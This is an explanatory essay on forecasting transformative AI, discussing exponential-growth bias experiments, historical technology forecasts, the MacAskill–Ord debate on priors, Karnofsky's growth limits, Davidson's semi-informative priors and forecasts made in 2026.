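Their main evidence comes from a logic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Fewer than a quarter give the right answer, E and 7. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, most people know at once to check the beer drinker and the 17-year-old, although the logic is the same. Cosmides (1989) took this to show a specialised ability to detect people who take a benefit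 without meeting its conditions. Dan Sperber and colleagues (1995) replied that the wording of a rule can draw attention to the cases that break it, and in their experiments people also did well with rules that had nothing to do with cheating.

Even if Cosmides is right, there are several gaps between her theory and the claim that people can't foresee what technology will do.

- Evolution did not stop with farming. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread separately in Europe and East Africa within the past several thousand years, and Ali Akbari and colleagues (2024) found signs of recent selection at several hundred places in the genomes of West Eurasians. Tooby and Cosmides can fairly answer that changes in single genes are much easier than a new mental program.
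- People learn most of what they need from one another. Nobody evolved to read, yet billions of people do. A forecaster who uses compound interest tables and logarithms has abilities that no one had in a foraging band, with much the same brain.
- Knowing where a mind evolved does not reveal its limits. No ancestor needed to predict an eclipse, but Babylonian astronomers learned to do it from centuries of records.

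Wilson's remark was also about emotions and institutions, and a mismatch in either would make people respond badly to a danger whether or not they foresaw it. Evolution might well explain a weakness in forecasting once an experiment has found one, but it can't establish by itself that the weakness exists.

### Experiments on accelerating growth

Experiments have found that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate intuitively what it would be five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of the participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

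People weren't simply adding the same amount each year. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that most answers fitted a rule in which people do multiply, but by far too little:

estimated growth per year = α × e^(βb)

Here b is the true exponent, which is 1 in the example, α is a general adjustment, and β measures how much of the exponent people take into account. For most people β was about 0.2 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, a person multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.7, and estimates about 400 instead of 22,000. Explaining exponential growth to participants beforehand did not help. Wagenaar and Han Timmers showed in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) that longer records do not help either. This suggests that a chart covering more of history would not, on its own, correct people's intuitions.

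Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the same error outside the laboratory. American household surveys in 1977 and 1983 had asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 furniture loan with twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. Someone who says $1,200 might well answer 20 per cent. The rate is actually about 35 per cent, because the borrower repays some of the loan each month and so owes only about $570 on average. About 98 per cent of respondents gave too low a rate. Those who were further off borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for income, education and other differences. However, the loan question tests a mixture of skills, so it is weaker evidence about how people judge growth than the pollution index.

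During the COVID-19 pandemic, the 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* greatly underestimated the spread of an epidemic, even though exponential growth was being widely discussed. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2021) gave people a starting number of cases, told some the daily growth rate and others the doubling time, and asked for the number of cases thirty days later.

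| What people read | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who showed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Grows 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The error depends heavily on how fast the quantity grows and how the growth is described. When growth was slow and described by its doubling time, the median answer was slightly too high.

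Showing people a falling series, or asking them about time instead of quantity, can help even more. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. Five years later this series reaches 3, which people find much easier to believe than a rise from 3 to 22,026. The best quarter of those who predicted the value got it right. Others had to predict when the series would reach a given level. The correct year was always 1980, and the 75th percentile of their answers was 1980 or 1982. Some of this improvement may arise because a falling series can't go below zero, which leaves less room for error. Schonger and Sele found something similar in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020). Most people badly underestimated how many cases a public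 health measure would prevent, but the median person correctly judged how much time it would gain.

Attempts to help people understand exponential growth have had mixed results. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Joris Lammers and colleagues (2020) told Americans in March 2020 that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. The participants then estimated recent growth more accurately, and working through the growth in steps also helped. Logarithmic charts brought predictions close to the truth in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, but Alessandro Romano and colleagues (2020) found that people understood such charts less well than ordinary ones. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from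 a misunderstanding of the process, which it can't. Experience of rapid growth also seems to help. Gideon Keren (1983) found that Israelis, who were living with very high inflation, underestimated growth less than Canadians did.

This is the best supported of the three arguments, but it is about a narrow question. The experimenters tell people, or imply, that nothing will interrupt the growth, and then measure whether they can work out the result. A forecaster also has to judge whether the growth will continue. Most fast growth in nature and in markets levels off, so guessing low is often sensible. In 1960 the world's population was 3 billion and rising by about 60 million a year. Someone who kept adding 60 million a year would have forecast 7 billion for 2026, while steady growth at 2 per cent would have given 11 billion. The actual figure is about 8.3 billion, so the biased forecast would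 have been closer than the correctly compounded one, and far closer than von Foerster's curve.

### Technologies that people did foresee

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of foresight. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" dropped from aircraft on cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. He had his patent on the idea kept secret because he could see its military use. In the same month that Szilard had the idea, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

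In March 1940, more than five years before the first nuclear test, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum on the uranium bomb for the British government. They predicted that such a bomb could destroy the centre of a large city, that the wind would spread deadly radioactivity, and that nobody could use the bomb without killing many civilians. They also argued that, since there was no good defence, the best reply would be to threaten an enemy with the same weapon. This is the basic logic of nuclear deterrence, and they worked it out before anyone knew whether a bomb was possible. They did, however, greatly underestimate how much uranium a bomb needed. In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck warned that an arms race would follow and that the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years. The monopoly ended in 1949, when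 the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

Predictions about what people would do with the weapons were less accurate. Wells expected an atomic war to lead to a world government. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Climate change has a similar history. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius, which is too high but the right order of magnitude. He thought a large increase would take thousands of years at the rate people were then burning coal. The concentration has risen by almost half since he wrote. Arrhenius understood the mechanism but did not foresee the growth in fuel use, which is the kind of mistake we would expect from Wagenaar's experiments.

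These are famous successes, so they are little evidence of how often people get it right. Richard Albright (2002) ran a fairer test. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000, and Albright asked a panel to judge the list afterwards. The panel rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computing and communications as correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggested that computing did better because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967, which gave the forecasters a trend to follow. People can evidently forecast technology thirty years ahead in some fields, but knowing that an innovation will exist doesn't tell them much about how it will affect society.

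### The record on AI

Early forecasts of AI were usually too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

More recent forecasts of test results have instead tended to underestimate progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score that AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their median forecast was 12.7 per cent, and the actual score was 50.3 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on AI put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent. Superforecasters,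 people with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, and in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) it judged from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

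This pattern of underestimates fits the psychology experiments but fits badly with the claim that progress can't be foreseen. Forecasters who are repeatedly too low can correct the error by raising their forecasts, so the problem is their method.

Forecasts of what AI will do to people's work have often been too high. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train them. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced software developers expected AI tools to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. The tools made them 19 per cent slower, and afterwards they still believed they had worked faster. Economists and AI researchers whom METR asked for forecasts expected an even larger saving. The tools have improved much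 since, so the trial is little evidence about AI today, but it is a good example of how a forecaster can underestimate the technology and overestimate its effects.

### If nobody can foresee it

Writers who call the future unimaginable usually go on to describe it. Morris told 80,000 Hours that to understand what is coming we would need to understand things nobody has ever seen, which he considers impossible by definition. In the same conversation he said the boundaries of humanity as we know it will probably come to an end within a hundred years. Our World in Data opens its article by calling technological changes "unimaginable until they happen", and later says AI could squeeze decades of change into a year, give immense power to whoever controls it, or escape control entirely.

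Morris illustrates his point with a turkey that has eaten its corn safely every morning for most of a year. It concludes that it will always be safe, and the next day is Thanksgiving. To foresee this, it would have needed to understand the human calendar. Since we can't know our own future in that way, Morris recommends studying long-run trends and the forces that drive and disrupt them. But the trends a turkey could measure, such as its own weight, would have pointed upwards until the last morning, and only knowing why the farmer was feeding it would have helped.

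One can reduce the tension by predicting how large a change will be without predicting what it will consist of, as Morris does in his 5,000-point projection. This position is coherent, but it doesn't support a forecast that the change will be good or bad. Someone who knew only that output would rise enormously could not have predicted whether people would end up in poor health, like early farmers, or eventually benefit, like industrial workers.

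If people cannot foresee the consequences of AI, the timeline can't support a confident prediction of abundance, of extinction or of life going on much as before. Anyone who makes one of these forecasts has to rely on other evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests, who controls them or how quickly firms adopt them. Using that evidence means accepting that people can foresee some consequences.

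Ricardo's error and the low forecasts of AI test scores do support a weaker claim, that strangeness or the lack of a precedent in living memory is a poor reason to think a change won't happen. People predict better when they understand a mechanism, as Frisch and Peierls did, or can follow a steady trend, as Kahn and Wiener could in computing. They are worse at predicting dates, and worse still at predicting how other people will react. A forecaster who accepts this would give wide ranges for dates and reactions, extending them in both directions because Malthus expected too little change and Marx too much.

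## Turning the timeline into a probability

In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the remaining feudal states at once, because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People have made similar claims about many other moments, and most must have been wrong, since only one moment can be the best in ten thousand ages. Sceptics suspect that people who expect transformative AI this century are making the same mistake.

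In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) quotes Li Si as an example of how easily people overrate their own time. In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) lists other periods that could have seemed decisive to people living through them, including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars.

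How much such cases weaken the argument depends on what people claimed. The king did unify China, in 221 BC, and although his dynasty soon fell, emperors ruled for most of the next two thousand years. Someone in Manchester in 1845 who thought they were living through an extraordinary change was also right. These people were wrong only if they meant that no other time would ever matter as much. To count as transformative, AI needs only to bring a change as large as those brought by farming or industry, and several changes of that size can happen over the course of history.

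### MacAskill's low prior

MacAskill assesses the stronger claim. He calls a time influential if a person living then can do a lot of good by spending resources directly instead of investing them for later. How influential a time is depends on what people know as well as on what is happening.

His 2019 post gives civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, so its expected lifespan is a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if only the first tenth are candidates. The later paper counts people instead. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a person's chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.

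Evidence can overcome a very low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who sees the cards dealt in that order should believe it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the better explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the conclusion that we live at the most influential time is suspicious in the same way. Present events are easier to notice than past or future ones, and people who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it.

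He puts numbers on this with Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10,000, while a medical trial that just passes the usual test of significance provides a factor of about 3. MacAskill guesses that at least one of the past hundred centuries would have shown equally convincing signs of being the most influential. That limits the factor to 100 and the probability to about 1 in 1,000. His post ends with a range of 0.1 to 1 per cent, which he admits feels "very made-up".

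He also argues that influence has grown with knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done more good by passing money on to us. If knowledge keeps growing, people after us will be better placed than we are, which is a reason to save money but has little bearing on when transformative AI will arrive. If it came in 2040 and nobody could do much to steer it, 2040 would not count as influential by MacAskill's definition, so his low prior can't serve as a prior on transformative AI.

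### Ord's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post that MacAskill's choice of prior was doing most of the work. Some events, such as human extinction or one set of values taking permanent control, can happen only once and rule out later turning points. Early centuries are therefore more likely to contain the decisive event than late ones. Ord suggested starting from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen on the next occasion from how often it has happened before:

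chance on the next trial = (events so far + 1) ÷ (trials so far + 2)

The added numbers act like two imaginary trials, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. Ord took the species to be 2,000 centuries old with no such event so far, which makes the chance for the next century 1 in 2,002. He thought it better to measure history by lives lived than by centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, he wrote, so the next century is more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth. Measured this way, the chance is about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent with another standard prior.

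MacAskill had several objections. By Laplace's rule, the first person ever born should have given themselves a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person in history, even if they knew billions would follow. If only three people were ever going to live, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three-quarters, when they should add up to one because one of the three has to be. The answer also changes with the starting date, which could be the origin of mammals, of *Homo sapiens* or of the computer.

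Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, only for events that prevent later ones or for cases where nobody knows how many people are still to come. He thought MacAskill's prior implied far too small a chance of extinction in the next century. But he conceded that his own prior, in its simplest form, gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of having reached the present without a decisive event.

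Ord also pointed out that someone unsure which prior to use should give some weight to each. A 10 per cent weight on his figure of 5 per cent gives a probability of 0.5 per cent, 500 times MacAskill's 1 in 100,000. MacAskill replied that 2,000 uneventful centuries should shift the weight away from any prior that made an early event likely, and Ord accepted that this could reduce or remove the effect. In the published paper, MacAskill calls Ord's prior "a red herring" and argues that reasons to think early people are influential should be treated as evidence rather than built into the prior.

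MacAskill seems right that Laplace's rule works badly for superlatives. But the rule is easier to defend for the arrival of a transition, which isn't a superlative. Ord's switch from centuries to lives raised his answer a hundredfold without any new evidence.

### Karnofsky's sum

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, tries to show that the present is already unusual, whatever happens with AI. He adapts a calculation by Robin Hanson. Suppose the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years:

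1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

The economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. For the number of atoms in the galaxy, Karnofsky takes a high estimate of its mass and divides by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind:

(4.5 × 10^12 suns × 2 × 10^30 kg) ÷ (1.67 × 10^−27 kg) ≈ 5.4 × 10^69

Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. People could not use atoms from other galaxies, because even light takes more than 8,200 years to cross our own.

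One could object that economic value isn't made of atoms, since a better song uses no more matter than a worse one. Karnofsky accepts that future technology might get that much value from an atom, but thinks this would require a bigger change in how people live than all of history so far has brought. Even if every atom could support a million times as much value, growth at 2 per cent a year would last only about 700 years longer. He also cites a similar calculation for energy, in which use growing by 2.3 per cent a year reaches the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

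Karnofsky concludes that growth like today's can last at most about 82 more centuries, which probably makes this one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. He expects this growth to end in stagnation, in collapse, or in an explosion of growth that stops at physical limits.

But the calculation proves only that growth must slow within some thousands of years. A gradual slowdown beginning in 1970 or in AD 5000 would be consistent with that. If present growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be 1.2 per cent. And although transformative AI would speed growth up, growth could slow without speeding up first.

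MacAskill makes a similar calculation over 10,000 years and calls fast growth the strongest reason to think our time is unusually influential. He agrees that it makes the next few thousand years stand out from the rest of the future, but says it doesn't single out this century. Karnofsky relies on Roodman's curve to get from an unusual era to an unusual century, but that curve has overestimated growth for most of the period since 1960.

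### How good the evidence has to be

Karnofsky addresses the special-time objection in *Forecasting transformative AI*. In 2021 he put the probability that this is the most important century at 15 to 30 per cent. He says the low prior on such a claim came close to explaining his past hesitation. The prior is low because this is one century among many. If the future is as long as the past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, depending on when we date the start of humanity. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there are tens of millions.

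He answers that the far future can't contain the decisive century if the decision comes early. If people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that any given one of those centuries is the crucial one is 1 in 1,000, however long the civilisation lasts afterwards. He acknowledges that this still leaves a large gap. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to between 15 and 30 per cent requires a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430, more than the 100 that statisticians often call decisive.

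To close the gap, he points to today's fast growth and to how recently people started work on AI, since the first programmable electronic computers are less than a century old. Both help, but growth has been fast for two centuries and may stay fast for many more, so it can't raise the probability for this century by a factor of hundreds.

Karnofsky also distrusts the objection because it is so general. Some people presumably will live in the most important century, and they should be wary of any rule that would reliably lead them to conclude they don't. That is true, but such a rule could still be correct for 999 centuries out of a thousand. His point shows only that people should drop the rule when they have strong enough evidence that their century is the exception, which MacAskill never denied.

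Another form of the objection is that people have been wrong about AI before. Karnofsky relies on Open Philanthropy's review of past forecasts, which found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrower commercial systems, so there was only one period of inflated hopes for human-level machines. He takes the steadiness of recent growth more seriously as an objection, and says it makes him sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 in particular.

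In 2021 Holden Karnofsky estimated the chance of AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put it at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Supporting these forecasts takes less evidence than supporting the separate claim that this is the most important century, because many centuries could each bring a transformative technology.

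### How much the unit decides

Farming and industry are two past transitions, so one might use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of a third. None of these writers makes the calculation below, which is an illustration and not a forecast. It shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a trial.

| What counts as a trial | Period covered | Trials | Chance per trial | Chance in the next century |
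|---|---|---|---|---|
| A century | 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A century | The warm period in which people have farmed | 117 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| A billion births | Everyone ever born, on PRB's figures | 117 | 2.5% | 28% |
| A doubling of world output | Two million years, on Hanson's figures | about 25 | 11% | 44% |

In each row the chance per trial is 3 divided by the number of trials plus 2. The third row assumes 13 billion births in the next century, about the present rate. The last assumes five doublings, which is what growth of 3.6 per cent a year would bring:

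1 − (1 − 3/27)^5 ≈ 44%

(If the chance falls after each uneventful doubling, as the rule strictly requires, the answer is 42 per cent.)

So two events give a probability of 0.1 per cent or 44 per cent, depending on the unit we count as a trial, and each unit assumes a different theory of what causes transitions. Centuries are the right unit if a transition is equally likely in any century, however many people are alive and whatever they know. Births are right if each person has the same chance of starting a transition. Doublings of the economy make sense if growth keeps bringing new technologies within reach, which is one of the causes Hanson suggested for his eras. Something like the second or third theory seems more plausible than the first, since a few million foragers had fewer chances to invent steam power than a billion people did. This judgement comes from economics and gets no support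 from Laplace's rule.

The calculation has other faults:

- The second row's period starts at about the time of a transition, which guarantees at least one event. If we leave farming out and count only industry, the chance falls from 2.5 to 1.7 per cent.
- Changing the period matters for doublings too. Roodman's series has only about 16 of them since 10,000 BC, which would raise the 44 per cent to 60.
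- Farming and industry may not be two cases of the same thing. Someone who added the control of fire or the first cities would get higher figures, and someone who thought industry unique would get lower ones.
- A transition isn't a single event with a date. Domesticating cereals took about thirty centuries, and any of them could count as the one in which the transition happened.
- The next transition might have nothing to do with AI.

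### Davidson's trials

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, faces the same choices in a more careful calculation and shows how each one affects the answer. He forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet.

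With one trial a year and 64 failures by 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks this is much too high, because the rule also implies a 50 per cent chance that researchers would succeed in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. If each trial were a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years would be 99 per cent. He therefore uses a more general formula:

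chance on the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v is how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. When v is small, failures lower the estimate quickly. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1, which gives 1 in 66 for the year after 2020. Davidson prefers an N of about 300, which gives 1 in 364 for that year and a 4 per cent chance by 2036.

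He estimates N from several groups of comparable cases. In 11 successful scientific and engineering projects, the median time to success was 75 years. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. He also assumes that history has had two transformative events and adjusts for the pace of technological progress, which suggests a first-year chance below 1 in 130. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts any N from 100 to 1,000.

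Davidson also considers the objection that people have been trying to automate their work since society began, so the count should start in 5000 BC. If every year since then counts as an equal trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to about 0.2 per cent, almost whatever N is. But a year in the Bronze Age contained far less research than a year in the twentieth century. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, an N of 300 gives about 3 per cent, not far below his original 4 per cent.

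The measure of effort also matters for recent decades. With his central starting assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 per cent if each year counts as a trial, 8 per cent if trials are based on researchers' time and 15 per cent if they are based on computing power, which he expected to grow quickly. He combined these estimates, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and settled on 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18, and 20 per cent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35.

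Even the low end is well above MacAskill's 1 in 100,000, though the two figures are estimates of different things. Davidson finds that anyone who wants a probability much below 5 per cent for 2036 must have expected, before AI research began, that success would take hundreds or thousands of years. Karnofsky fairly concludes that a few decades of failure are a weak argument against success in the next few decades.

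Davidson acknowledges that the method ignores how close AI is to the goal and how fast it is getting there, which some people consider the most important evidence available. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the version that counts years will give only a 2.6 per cent chance of AGI in the decade to 2036. That estimate takes no account of the progress from 2020 to 2026, when AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to doing much of the programming at the companies that build them.

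### Adding evidence about AI

Such evidence should change the starting probability according to Bayes' rule. The table treats each of the four results above as the prior probability of a transition this century, then updates it with Bayes factors of 10 and 100.

| Prior | After evidence with a factor of 10 | After evidence with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 72% |
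| 28% | 80% | 97% |
| 44% | 89% | 99% |

The choice of prior still matters a good deal with a factor of 10, but with a factor of 100, every prior except the lowest makes a transition likely.

The Bayes factor is hard to estimate, because impressive results can be weak evidence. AI's rapid progress on mathematics problems is very likely if a transition is coming this century, but also fairly likely if AI will be a large but ordinary technology. If it were twice as likely in the first case, the Bayes factor would be only 2. Most firms report that AI has had no effect on their productivity. This is only weak evidence against a transition, because the Industrial Revolution also began slowly. AI that ran a research programme from start to finish with no human help would be much stronger evidence for a transition, because few people who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology would predict it.

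A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. Ten test scores that rise together because companies trained larger models are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Someone who chose doublings as the unit because growth has accelerated has already used that acceleration, so they can't count it again as a separate reason to expect a transition.

### Forecasts in 2026

Current forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). It set a demanding standard, requiring AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen by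 then, a median date of 2050. Because that date is conditional, the two answers imply a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050, not 50.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two questions with less demanding tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must hold a convincing conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and a reading test, and learn an old Atari game. For the "first general AI system", a system must withstand two hours of questioning by judges trying to expose it as a machine, pass harder tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car. In late July 2026, the site's forecast was August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second.

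| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |

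The Decoder reported Clark's figures in May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but a company's target isn't a forecast. None of these events is itself a transition. A system that met the Metaculus tests might change the economy very little, while one that met the institute's standard could do most office work better than almost anyone.

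The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on measured trends in AI. Its main early milestone is a system that could replace an AI company's entire programming staff. One trend it uses comes from METR, which estimates the length of task that a given model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It had doubled roughly every six and a half months since 2019. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

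Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. If the trend continues, AI would reach 2,000 hours in the summer of 2028 with a doubling every four months, or in early 2030 with one every six and a half months. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can yet check whether the trend continues that far.

The choice between the two doubling times shifts the date by less than two years, so it can't explain the gap between 2028 and 2050. Much of that gap depends on whether a system that completes long programming tasks half the time would also be reliable at messier work. It also depends on whether AI will speed up AI research, and on whether companies can keep adding computing power at the recent rate. Ord, who argued for the higher prior in 2019, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective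 Altruism Forum discussion of his work on AI and computing power.

None of these questions is about the length of human history. If new fossils doubled the age of *Homo sapiens*, the first row of the Laplace table would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, but forecasters at Metaculus and the AI Futures Project would have no reason to change their forecasts. They would have a reason if METR built longer tasks and found that the latest models failed most of them.
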